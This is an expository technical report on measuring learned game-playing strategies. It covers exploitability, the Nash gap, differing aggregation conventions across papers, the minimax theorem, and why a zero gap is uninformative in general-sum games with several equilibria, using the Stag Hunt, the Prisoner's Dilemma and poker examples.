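# Evaluating learned strategies in games with many equilibria: exploitability, the Nash gap, and measures that combine payoff with stability

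## Games, equilibria and deviation gains

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on the choices of several parties. Its games include chess, poker, auctions and price wars. Machine learning researchers train programs to play such games and need to know how good the learned strategies are. The usual test calculates how much a player could gain by departing from a strategy, or by playing as well as possible against it. This is a sound measure of quality for two players with strictly opposed interests. But many other games have several stable outcomes, some of which pay everyone far better than others, and a test of stability alone cannot distinguish between them. Researchers have therefore proposed measures that also account for payoff.

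### Players, strategies and payoffs

A finite game consists of a set of players, a list of actions for each player, and a payoff function that assigns each player a number for every combination of actions. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes the same object in machine-learning terms, as a one-step environment that gives each player a separate reward.

A strategy is a player's rule for choosing. It is pure if it always picks the same action, and mixed if it attaches probabilities to several. A profile is one strategy for each player, taken together. The payoff of a mixed profile is an expected value, in which each combination of actions counts in proportion to how often it comes up when the players randomise independently. (Players who act on a shared random signal need definitions of their own.)

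In a constant-sum game, the players' payoffs always add up to the same number, so with two players, one side's gain is the other's loss. If that number is zero, the game is zero-sum. In a general-sum game, the total can vary. Most dealings between people or firms are general-sum, since the parties can all do well or all do badly.

Three small games are enough to show how the measures behave. In each table the row player's payoff comes first. Rock, Paper, Scissors is zero-sum:

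| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| **Paper** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Scissors** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

The Prisoner's Dilemma is general-sum. Each player either cooperates (C) or defects (D):

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 1 |
| **D** | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

These payoffs come from Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026). *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* uses C for "Confess", but "cooperate" is the more common reading and the one that fits the payoffs. If both players toss a coin to choose between C and D, all four cells are equally likely and each player expects (0.6 + 0 + 1 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.45.

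The Stag Hunt goes back to a story in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a deer only if everyone stays at his post, while a hare is within reach of any one of them. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, attached these payoffs to it:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

### Best responses and Nash equilibrium

A player's best response is a strategy that earns the most against the other players' fixed strategies. A mixed strategy earns a weighted average of what its component actions earn, so it can never earn more than the best of them, and at least one best response is always a pure strategy. In a small payoff table, one can find a best response by comparing entries. The best response to Rock is Paper. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best response is always D, which earns 1 instead of 0.6 if the other player cooperates and 0.2 instead of 0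 if the other player defects. In the Stag Hunt, the best response is to copy the other hunter.

A profile is a Nash equilibrium if every player's strategy is a best response to the other players' strategies. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one, if players may randomise. Rock, Paper, Scissors has exactly one, in which both players choose each action a third of the time. The Prisoner's Dilemma also has exactly one, (D, D), which pays each player 0.2, although another profile would pay each of them 0.6. The Stag Hunt has equilibria at (Stag, Stag) and (Hare, Hare), and a mixed one in which each hunter chooses Stag with probability 0.75. Stag then pays 4 × 0.75 = 3 on average, the same as Hare.

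The definition of a Nash equilibrium covers only deviations by one player at a time, so (D, D) is an equilibrium even though both players could do better by switching together.

### What a program learns, and why its return is a poor guide

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. The result is a policy, which Fan and Farina (2026) define in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* as a mapping from the private information a player holds to a probability distribution over the available actions. A poker player's policy covers every hand and betting history that could arise, and in game theory the whole mapping is a single strategy. In self-play, the agent's opponents during training are copies of itself or other agents learning alongside it.

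The natural score for an agent is its return, the total reward it collects in an episode, averaged over many episodes. This works well in a fixed environment but is misleading when the environment contains other learners, because the return then depends on their behavior too. If two copies of one policy play Rock, Paper, Scissors against each other, their average return is 0 whether they mix evenly or always play Rock, though anyone could beat the always-Rock policy by playing Paper. Garrido-Merchán reports a zero-sum training run in which the return stayed at zero over two thousand steps while a measure of the distance to equilibrium rose from 0.036 to 1.202.

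In general-sum games, the return can even fall while every learner improves. Suppose two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma start out cooperating and earn 0.6 each. Either agent can do better by switching to defection on its own, and a competent learning rule will make that switch. Once both agents defect, they earn 0.2 each. A plot of average return would look like a failed training run, even though each agent has correctly learned its best response.

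One way to evaluate a learned strategy is to test the agent against an opponent it did not meet in training. Fan and Farina note that researchers often do this in large games, where a best response is hard to compute. The result depends on the choice of opponent. The alternative is to let a player deviate from the strategy profile in whatever way benefits it most and measure how much it gains.

### The deviation gain and the Nash gap

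Write π for a profile, uᵢ(π) for player i's expected payoff under it, and π₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone except i. The deviation gain of player i is

δᵢ(π) = [ max over πᵢ′ of uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) ] − uᵢ(π)

In words: replace player i's strategy with a best response, keep everyone else's as it was, and record the improvement. The Nash gap is the total over all n players,

NashConv(π) = δ₁(π) + δ₂(π) + … + δₙ(π)

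*OpenSpiel* (2019), the paper that introduced a widely used software library for research on learning in games, calls the Nash gap NashConv. A player can always "deviate" to the strategy it already has, so no gain is negative. The gap is therefore zero exactly when every gain is zero, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

At (C, C) in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who switches to D earns 1 instead of 0.6, so each player's deviation gain is 0.4 and the Nash gap is 0.8. At (D, D), switching would lower a player's payoff from 0.2 to 0, so both gains are zero. At (Stag, Hare), the stag hunter could raise its payoff from 0 to 3 by switching, and the hare hunter from 3 to 4, so the Nash gap is 4.

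A profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium if no single player's deviation gain exceeds ε. By that standard, (C, C) is a 0.4-Nash equilibrium, and its payoff is three times that of the only exact equilibrium. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, warns that approximate and exact equilibria can have very different payoffs, as they do here. A small gap means that no player has much reason to deviate alone, but it doesn't guarantee payoffs close to those of any equilibrium.

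### Sum, average or maximum

Researchers agree on the individual gains but combine them differently. *OpenSpiel* adds them up to get NashConv and, for two-player constant-sum games, divides the total by the number of players to get what it calls exploitability. *Preference-CFR* (2024) also calls the average exploitability, as do Fan and Farina, who apply the term to games with any number of players. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) uses the term for the undivided sum. Liu and colleagues use it for the largest gain of any one player, as does Ganzfried (2026) in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*.

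The cooperative profile (C, C) thus scores 0.8 by the sum and 0.4 by either of the other two rules. The average and the maximum agree there only because the players' positions are symmetric:

| Game and profile | Gains | Sum | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, Paper, Scissors: (Rock, Rock) | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Rock, Paper, Scissors: (Rock, Paper) | 2 and 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: (C, C) | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
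| Prisoner's Dilemma: (C, D) | 0.2 and 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Stag Hunt: (Stag, Hare) | 3 and 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt: (Stag, Stag) | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The maximum, sum and average of the players' deviation gains are zero at exactly the same profiles. At other profiles, each only bounds the others. The maximum is at most the sum, and the sum is at most n times the maximum, where n is the number of players. *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* (2023) uses the first inequality to bound its own version of exploitability. Fan and Farina state the relation using the average: if the average gain is at most ε, the largest gain is at most nε. With ten players, an average of 0.1 could mean that every player can gain 0.1, or that one player can gain 1 and the rest nothing.

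The choice of rule can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one player always chooses Rock, while the other chooses Paper with probability 10/12 and Rock and Scissors with probability 1/12 each. The first player expects −0.75 and could get 0.75 by switching to Scissors, a gain of 1.5. The second expects 0.75 and could get 1 by always choosing Paper, a gain of 0.25. At (Rock, Rock), each player could gain 1 by switching to Paper. The first profile is therefore closer to equilibrium by the sum of the gains (1.75 against 2), but (Rock, Rock) is closer by the maximum (1 against 1.5). Two papers using different rules could correctly report opposite rankings of the same two profiles.

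The maximum deviation gain corresponds directly to the definition of an ε-Nash equilibrium. The sum is easier to minimise by small steps, because it changes more smoothly as the strategies change. Ganzfried compared the two as training objectives in three-player Kuhn poker, a simplified poker with one round of betting, played here with a five-card deck. Minimising the maximum reduced the maximum gain to 0.0236, while minimising the sum reduced it to 0.0016. With three players, a maximum of 0.0016 is compatible with any sum from 0.0016 to 0.0048, so this figure cannot be compared with a NashConv from another paper without the individual gains.

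An older and narrower meaning of exploitability applies to a single strategy in a two-player constant-sum game. It is the amount by which the strategy's worst-case payoff falls below the value of the game, which is the highest payoff a player can guarantee. For example, the value of Rock, Paper, Scissors is 0, and Rock earns −1 against Paper, so Rock has an exploitability of 1. From here on, this report uses the word in this sense, except when discussing a paper's own usage.

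*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) and *Approximate exploitability* (2020) build all three combined measures from these shortfalls instead of deviation gains. In two-player constant-sum games, this leaves the total and the average unchanged but can change the maximum. At (Rock, Paper), both strategies fall short of the value by 1, whereas the deviation gains are 2 and 0. Both works describe an ε-Nash equilibrium as a profile whose largest shortfall is at most ε. Under that description, (Rock, Paper) would be an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = 1, even though the player holding Rock can gain 2 by switching.

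A common shortcut for computing the gap fails in general-sum games. In a zero-sum game, the players' current payoffs cancel, so the gap is the sum of what each would earn from a best response, and the 2022 paper on last-iterate convergence defines it that way. For payoffs that add up to a constant k, *OpenSpiel* subtracts k from this sum. General-sum games have no such constant. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the zero-sum shortcut would give 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 at (D, D), where the true gap is zero.

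Gains also depend on the units of payoff. Multiplying every payoff by ten multiplies every gain by ten and leaves the strategic situation unchanged. Garrido-Merchán writes the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, so each player at (C, C) can gain 2, where Liu and colleagues' table gives 0.4. In poker, some authors use milliblinds per hand, which are thousandths of the compulsory opening bet. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021) tried to reproduce earlier algorithms whose original papers variously reported the sum or the average of the gains, sometimes in milliblinds, and it used the average for all its own results. Comparing gaps across papers requires the same kind of conversion, but if a paper reports only the maximum gain and omits the individual gains, it can't be converted exactly to the sum.

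## Why exploitability is a clear measure in two-player constant-sum games

In a two-player constant-sum game, the Nash gap is the sum of the exploitabilities of the two players' strategies. A player can therefore judge its own strategy without knowing the opponent's.

### The minimax theorem

Let x be player 1's strategy and y player 2's, both possibly mixed, and let u(x, y) be player 1's expected payoff. The two payoffs add up to a constant k, so player 2 receives k − u(x, y) and does best by making u(x, y) as small as possible. Two quantities mark the extremes:

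floor(x) = min over y of u(x, y)

ceiling(y) = max over x of u(x, y)

The floor of x is the lowest average payoff that x can earn against any opponent. The ceiling of y is the highest average payoff that player 1 can earn against y. The payoff u(x, y) lies between floor(x) and ceiling(y), so no floor is higher than any ceiling.

With pure strategies alone, there can be a space between them. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, every action has a floor of −1 and a ceiling of 1. Randomising closes the space: the even mix has a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 0. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the highest floor and the lowest ceiling meet in every finite two-player constant-sum game:

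max over x of floor(x) = min over y of ceiling(y) = v

This is the minimax theorem, and v is the value of the game for player 1. Player 1 has a strategy that guarantees at least v, and player 2 has one that holds player 1 to at most v. Player 2's value is k − v.

The theorem follows from the existence of a Nash equilibrium. At an equilibrium (x, y), player 1 cannot do better against y, so u(x, y) = ceiling(y). Player 2 cannot lower player 1's payoff against x, so u(x, y) = floor(x). So floor(x) = ceiling(y), and since no floor exceeds any ceiling, these are the highest floor and the lowest ceiling. Nash's *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950) notes that for two-player zero-sum games, the theorem is equivalent to the existence of an equilibrium.

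### Splitting the gap

At any profile (x, y), player 1's deviation gain is ceiling(y) − u(x, y). Player 2's best response would push player 1 down to floor(x), so player 2 gains u(x, y) − floor(x). When the two gains are added, the current payoff cancels:

NashConv(x, y) = ceiling(y) − floor(x)

The gap is thus the best payoff available against player 2's strategy minus the worst payoff of player 1's. Subtracting and adding v gives

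NashConv(x, y) = [v − floor(x)] + [ceiling(y) − v]

Neither bracket can be negative, because v is both the most that player 1 can guarantee and the least that player 2 can hold player 1 to. The first bracket depends only on x and is the exploitability of player 1's strategy, while the second depends only on y and is the exploitability of player 2's. Leal (2026), in *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, defines NashConv directly in this form, and *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2020) gives the same split for games played over many steps.

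Take a player of Rock, Paper, Scissors who chooses Rock half the time and Paper and Scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays Rock breaks even, and one who always plays Scissors loses 0.25 per round. Paper beats Rock half the time and loses to Scissors a quarter of the time, which earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. The uneven mix therefore has a floor of −0.25, and since the value of the game is 0, its exploitability is 0.25. Here is the same mix against four opponents:

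| Opponent | Payoff to the uneven mix | Gain for its owner | Gain for the opponent | Nash gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always Rock | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Always Paper | −0.25 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Always Scissors | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

The individual gains change from row to row, but the gap always equals 0.25 plus the opponent's exploitability, which is 0 for the even mix and 1 for each pure strategy. A player's deviation gain is a poor measure of that player's strategy because it depends partly on the other player's mistakes.

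### A guarantee against every opponent

A strategy with exploitability e earns at least v − e on average against any opponent. This holds even if the opponent knows the full strategy, as long as they cannot predict its random choices. Over 1,000 rounds, the uneven mix loses at most 250 points on average, and only an opponent who plays Paper every round can make it lose that much.

Many games favour one seat, so players usually alternate seats to make the match fair. Suppose an agent's strategy has exploitability e₁ in the first seat and e₂ in the second. Over a pair of games, its expected total payoff is at least (v − e₁) + (k − v − e₂) = k − (e₁ + e₂), because the first seat's value v cancels. In a zero-sum game, k = 0, so the agent loses on average at most (e₁ + e₂)/2 per game, which is half the Nash gap. *OpenSpiel* reports this average as exploitability. *Student of Games* (2021), which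 presents a learning algorithm for games with and without hidden information, uses the same average and describes a strategy that scores zero as "perfect defence".

### Why players can swap equilibrium strategies

Suppose (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria. Each has a Nash gap of zero. The gap is the sum of the two strategies' exploitabilities, which are non-negative, so all four strategies have an exploitability of zero. The profiles (x, y′) and (x′, y) therefore also have a gap of zero and are equilibria too. In all four profiles, player 1's payoff is exactly v, because player 1's strategy guarantees at least v and player 2's strategy holds player 1 to at most v.

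Equilibria in two-player constant-sum games are interchangeable. If two players solve the game separately and find different equilibria, their strategies still form an equilibrium when they play each other. For the same reason, a researcher can evaluate one player's strategy from a learned profile and discard the other player's.

### One value, many equilibria

A two-player zero-sum game has a unique value but often has more than one equilibrium. Suppose player 1 in Rock, Paper, Scissors has a fourth action, Pass, that gives both players 0 whatever the opponent does. Player 1 can then guarantee the value by always passing, by mixing evenly over the other three actions, or by tossing a coin at the start to choose between these two plans. Any weighted average of two optimal strategies is also optimal, and Schmid concludes that a two-player zero-sum game has either one equilibrium or infinitely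 many.

Two-player Kuhn poker is a less artificial case. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card from a deck of a Jack, a Queen and a King, and the betting is limited to a single bet of one chip. When both sides play optimally, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. In equilibrium, the first player can bluff by betting with the Jack at any frequency from 0 to 1/3, provided it adjusts the rest of its play to match, such as by betting the King three times as often as the Jack.

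Players can thus swap whole equilibrium strategies but cannot freely combine parts of them. For example, a player who bluffed with a frequency of 1/3, as in one equilibrium, but never bet the King, as in another, would bet only with the worst card, so the opponent could profit by always calling. Schmid warns that a program that computes its moves during play can similarly follow some equilibrium at each decision and still be highly exploitable overall.

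Leal tested whether the choice among equilibria depends on the solver, the algorithm that computes the strategy, by running six solvers on six small games with known sets of equilibria, including Kuhn poker. Leal excluded nine of the 36 runs from the comparison because they did not bring the Nash gap below 0.02. Two of the solvers illustrate the main contrast. CFR+ (a variant of counterfactual regret minimization) keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done, plays actions with higher totals more often, and returns the average of its strategies over all iterations. R-NaD (Regularized Nash Dynamics) pulls its strategy towards a reference strategy, which it resets periodically, and returns the final strategy.

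In Kuhn poker, R-NaD reached a bluffing frequency of 0.180 and CFR+ reached 0.068. Neither solver involves randomness, so the difference comes from the algorithms. It also appeared in 180 randomly generated games in which player 1 had between one and three safe actions like Pass. Both solvers converged in 162 of these games. R-NaD found the most evenly randomised equilibrium in all 162, while CFR+ found a less random one in 94% of them. Extra computation did not bring the two together. In one of the six original games, CFR+ moved slightly further from R-NaD as Leal raised the number of iterations from 2,000 to 200,000. However, the equilibrium R-NaD reaches depends on its starting point. When Leal varied the initial reference strategy in Kuhn poker, the bluffing frequency ranged from about 0.08 to 0.18, and every result was an exact equilibrium.

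Exploitability cannot distinguish these strategies, since they all score zero or close to it. They can differ only against an opponent who makes mistakes. Leal tested the R-NaD and CFR+ strategies for Kuhn poker against opponents who folded or called too often. The R-NaD strategy did at least as well as the CFR+ strategy in all 25 settings, but its advantage was never more than 0.0181 chips per hand. In two of the other games, the CFR+ strategy did better against 17 of 25 opponents, and the differences were even smaller.

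Leal calls the effect modest. It is small in absolute terms, but 0.018 is about a third of what the first player loses per hand under best play. Some of the effect may reflect incomplete convergence, because the CFR+ strategy still had a Nash gap of about 0.01. Kuhn poker was the only game in the study with several moves in sequence, so the results are weak evidence about full-sized poker.

### What exploitability leaves out

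Exploitability does not depend on how much a strategy wins from weak opponents. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, the even mix averages 0 per round against someone who always plays Rock, while Paper would earn 1. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) reports the same effect in Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with six cards and two betting rounds. Against the most exploitable opponent tested, which raised far too often, a best response could win 1.26 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the compulsory opening bets). An equilibrium strategy won 0.018, and the StratFormer agent, which is trained to recognise an opponent's habits and adapt to them, won 0.839.

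This is an extreme case because of how Caen and colleagues built their opponents. They took an equilibrium strategy and changed how often it chose each action it already mixed. Each of those actions is a best response to an equilibrium strategy, so an opponent that chooses them in the wrong proportions loses nothing against it. Opponents that took plainly bad actions, such as folding the best possible hand, would lose to an equilibrium strategy as well.

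A second limit is that exploitability can fail to separate better strategies from worse ones when both are far from equilibrium. Schmid compares a strong chess player who has one losing line of play with a player who always resigns. The first is arguably much better, but both have the same exploitability because the worst-case opponent beats both every time. The measure does not reflect how likely an opponent is to find the losing line.

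Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested leading entries from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including the programs that had just come second and third. They computed a lower bound on how much each program could lose by playing it against a simple opponent that knew its strategy and looked one action ahead. Every program could lose more than 3.18 big blinds per hand, over four times the 0.75 that a player loses by folding every hand. Exploitability therefore ranks these programs below a player who always folds, even though they would be expected to beat that player in a tournament. It also did not reliably predict results between the programs, since Act1 had the lowest measured bound but lost to Slumbot in the competition.

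A score near zero is therefore much more informative than a high one. If a strategy's exploitability is 0.01, no opponent can push its average payoff more than 0.01 per game below the value of the game. If its exploitability is 3, some opponent can push its average payoff 3 below that value, but the strategy may still consistently beat ordinary opponents.

Researchers who train a population of strategies instead of one have a further objection to exploitability. In *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021) give an example in which player 1 has learned Rock, Paper and Scissors, while player 2 has learned only Rock. The equilibrium of this restricted game is Paper against Rock. Each of those strategies has an exploitability of 1 in the full game, so both players score the same even though player 1 has all the strategies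 it needs for perfect play. Their alternative, population effectivity, is the highest payoff a player can guarantee by mixing its learned strategies. It gives player 1's population a score of 0, which is the value of the game. Population effectivity is a better measure of what a player has learned, but exploitability correctly reflects that a player who always chose Paper would lose to Scissors.

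### The case for measuring the worst case

Defenders of worst-case measurement reply that opponents do find ways to beat even programs that seem unbeatable. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Their programs won more than 97% of games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. They won by luring KataGo into serious blunders, even though they did not play Go well, and human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help.

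The weakness was also hard to remove. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. One trained KataGo on positions from the original attack, and KataGo then never lost to the original attacker. But after further training, which used a small fraction of the computation used for the defence, that attacker again won at least 91% of its games. Another defence alternated nine rounds of attack and defence. A newly trained attacker still won 81% of games against the final program, using less than 5% as much training computation as that program. Measuring average strength had not revealed the weakness, because the program beat nearly all other opponents.

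Winnings against chosen opponents also depend on who those opponents are. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) warn in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* that algorithms developed against fixed opponents may become specialised to those opponents' flaws. They therefore replaced the test opponent with the current champion whenever progress levelled off. *Approximate exploitability* points out that head-to-head results can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. Exploitability has a fixed zero point and does not depend on a choice of opponents. Lisý and Bowling credit such an absolute measure with much of the progress in limit hold'em, a smaller form of poker in which researchers could calculate it.

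Finally, an agent that departs from equilibrium to exploit one opponent becomes exploitable by others. Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales (2018), in *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game*, note that a sophisticated opponent can deceive such an agent and then exploit it. StratFormer, for example, earned 0.05 big blinds per hand less against an equilibrium opponent than the equilibrium strategy did on the same deals. It also did clearly worse than that strategy against two of the twelve flawed opponents, though it did better by an average of 0.106 over all twelve.

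These replies are strongest where opponents can study a program and search for its weaknesses, as Wang and colleagues did, and weaker where opponents are many, varied and unable to adapt. They also do not resolve Schmid's objection about ranking. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, KataGo's worst-case payoff in those matches was below −0.94, close to the −1 a program would get by resigning on the first move.

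## Why a zero gap says little when equilibria differ

The Nash gap is a good measure in two-player constant-sum games because all equilibria have the same value, and strategies taken from different equilibria still form an equilibrium when combined. General-sum games need not have either property. In *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Wellman (2024) accept distance to equilibrium as a possible measure for purely adversarial games, but find it less clear what to measure when there are several equilibria. Three small games show what goes wrong when researchers rank strategies by the gap alone, although each objection has a serious reply.

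### Equilibria can differ in payoff

All three equilibria of the Stag Hunt have a gap of zero, but (Stag, Stag) pays each hunter 4, while (Hare, Hare) and the mixed equilibrium pay 3. In the mixed equilibrium, the hunters make different choices in 2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 37.5% of rounds, and the one hunting stag then catches nothing. If a joint stag hunt paid 400 instead of 4, the gap at (Hare, Hare) would still be zero, because a hunter who switched alone would still get 0.

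This matters because learning programs often fail to find the best equilibrium. If they reliably found it, a zero gap would imply a high payoff. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (2021) analyses policy-gradient learning, which repeatedly adjusts a policy in the direction that raises its expected payoff. A hunter who learns this way becomes more likely to choose Stag only while Stag pays more than Hare against the current partner. With the payoffs used here, that requires the partner to choose Stag more than 3/4 of the time. The threshold rises to 10/11 if a joint stag hunt pays 4, a lone hare hunter gets 3, two hare hunters get 1 each, and a lone stag hunter loses 9. Most starting points then lead away from the better equilibrium. The paper proves that policy-gradient learning is very unlikely to find (Stag, Stag) when the penalty for hunting stag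 alone is large enough.

*Generalized Response Objectives for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wang and Wellman, 2024) raises the same concern about the double oracle method. This algorithm starts with a few strategies, finds an equilibrium among them, adds each player's best response to it, and repeats. It stops when it reaches an equilibrium of the full game, whatever the payoffs. In bargaining games, Wang and Wellman trained new strategies to give some weight to the other player's payoff, and the resulting equilibria had much higher total payoffs.

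### Equilibrium strategies may not fit together

In the Battle of the Sexes, two people want to spend the evening together, but player 1 prefers the opera and player 2 prefers football:

| | Opera | Football |
|---|---|---|
| **Opera** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Football** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both matching outcomes are equilibria. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each player chooses their own favourite with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of only 2/3.

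Suppose a researcher trains a pair of agents twice, and the runs reach (Opera, Opera) and (Football, Football). Both profiles have a gap of zero. If the researcher then pairs player 1 from the first run with player 2 from the second, they play (Opera, Football), and both get a payoff of 0. Either player could gain 1 by switching, so the gap is 2. The opposite pairing, (Football, Opera), also gives both players 0, but each could gain 2 by switching, so the gap is 4.

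The gap is therefore a property of a profile, not of a single strategy. In a two-player constant-sum game, the gap is the sum of two numbers, each of which depends on only one player's strategy. That isn't possible here, because the gaps at the two matching outcomes add up to 0 and the gaps at the two mismatched outcomes add up to 6. If the gap were such a sum, the two totals would be equal, since each would count every strategy's number once.

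One reply is to score each strategy by its worst-case payoff, which can be computed without specifying a partner. Player 1 can guarantee an expected payoff of 2/3 by choosing Opera a third of the time, while always choosing Opera guarantees only 0. But this guarantee protects against a partner who wants to do harm, and in this game a partner who avoids player 1 also gets 0. If both players adopt their safest strategies, each expects 2/3, less than either would get if they met at the opera or at the football.

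Ganzfried and colleagues use a version of this game to make the same point, but their experiment also shows that an equilibrium strategy can succeed even when the other players are not following that equilibrium. They entered an exact equilibrium strategy for three-player Kuhn poker in matches against ten agents from a class project, which ranged from neural networks to hand-written rules. The equilibrium strategy won about 281,000 chips overall, and the next best agent won about 254,000. A second strategy from the same family of equilibria did equally well. However, poker players compete and have no need to match each other's actions, so the choice of equilibrium is likely to matter less there than in the Battle of the Sexes.

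### A better outcome can have a larger gap

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the gap is 0.8 at (C, C) and 0 at (D, D), so choosing the profile with the smaller gap gives both players lower payoffs.

Wang and Wellman give a second example, the Traveler's Dilemma. Two players each name a whole number from 1 to 5. Each receives the lower of the two numbers plus 1, and if the numbers differ, the player who named the higher one also pays 2 to the other. If both name 5, each gets 6, but a player who switches to 4 gets 7. The same temptation to undercut by one exists at every matching pair except (1, 1):

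| Both players name | Payoff to each | Nash gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |

The gap ranks the lowest-paying of these profiles first and cannot distinguish among the other four, although their payoffs range from 3 to 6. Wang and Wellman suggest that one might prefer (5, 5) to the equilibrium, because its deviation gains are modest and its total payoff is three times as high. They add that double oracle and many standard learning methods always end at (1, 1).

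The best objection is that a high payoff is worth little if it will not last. van Damme (2002) explains the reasoning, which goes back to Nash, in *Strategic equilibrium*. If a theory recommends a strategy to every player, and the players know the theory, it must recommend an equilibrium, because otherwise at least one player has a reason to ignore the advice. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, both players have a reason to ignore advice to cooperate.

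The objection is strong for agents that keep learning, since they tend to find the profitable deviation. It is weaker for agents whose strategies no longer change, and weaker still if the gain from deviating is small. A player at (5, 5) in the Traveler's Dilemma can raise its payoff by a sixth, while a player at (C, C) can raise its payoff by two thirds. So (C, C) has higher payoffs than (D, D) but is less stable, and comparing them requires the payoffs as well as the gap.

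### Can a theory of equilibrium selection repair the measure?

Nash's argument assumes that each game has a single rational prediction. As van Damme points out, this is a problem when a game has several equilibria, unless the theory also selects one. If everyone accepted the same selection theory, researchers could measure how far a profile is from the selected equilibrium, and players who followed the theory would play strategies from the same equilibrium. This would help with the Stag Hunt and the Battle of the Sexes, but not with the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has only one equilibrium.

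John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published the best-known theory of this kind in 1988, using two criteria called payoff dominance and risk dominance. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player a higher payoff. Risk dominance compares how safe the equilibria are for players who are unsure what the others will do. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) gives a simple test for games with two players and two actions. Each equilibrium is scored by multiplying the losses the two players would each suffer by switching alone, and the one with the larger product is risk-dominant.

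The loss from switching is a player's stability margin. The Nash gap leaves it out, because deviation gains are never negative. In the Stag Hunt, the two criteria select different equilibria:

| Equilibrium | Payoff to each | Nash gap | Each hunter's loss from switching | Product of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Stag, Stag) | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (Hare, Hare) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 9 |

(Stag, Stag) is payoff-dominant. (Hare, Hare) is risk-dominant, because a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to choose Stag or Hare expects 3 from Hare and 2 from Stag. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) describes the risk-dominant equilibrium of a symmetric game as the one with the larger basin of attraction, meaning that learning leads to it from more starting points. If both hunters start with the same probability of choosing Stag, learning leads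 to (Hare, Hare) whenever that probability is below 3/4.

Risk can vary widely while the equilibrium payoffs stay fixed. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) uses a Stag Hunt whose equilibria pay each player 2 or 1. As the payoff for hunting stag alone falls from −2 to −10, the product of the players' losses from deviating unilaterally rises from 9 to 121 at the safe equilibrium and stays at 1 at the better-paid one. The Nash gap is zero at both equilibria throughout.

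When the criteria conflict, Harsanyi and Selten give priority to payoff dominance. The usual defence is that players who could talk would agree on the better equilibrium, so they should be able to reach it without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson doubt this and imagine a bet in which you win $10,000 if a stranger accepts the same bet and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. Both people do better if both accept than if they decline, but van Damme and Carlsson think many people would hesitate even if they could talk first. They also note that Harsanyi and Selten knew the priority of payoff dominance was hard to justify.

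*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) varied how risk-averse learning agents were in a Stag Hunt played over many steps. The less risk-averse agents learned to hunt stag and earned a team return of about 60, while the most risk-averse hunted hare and earned about 20. Adding noise to the partner's behaviour sharply reduced the stag hunters' returns, but the hare hunters kept most of theirs. The paper calls the hare equilibrium risk-dominant. In its single-round payoffs, however, a player loses 2 by leaving either equilibrium, so the products of the two players' losses are equal and neither equilibrium risk-dominates the other.

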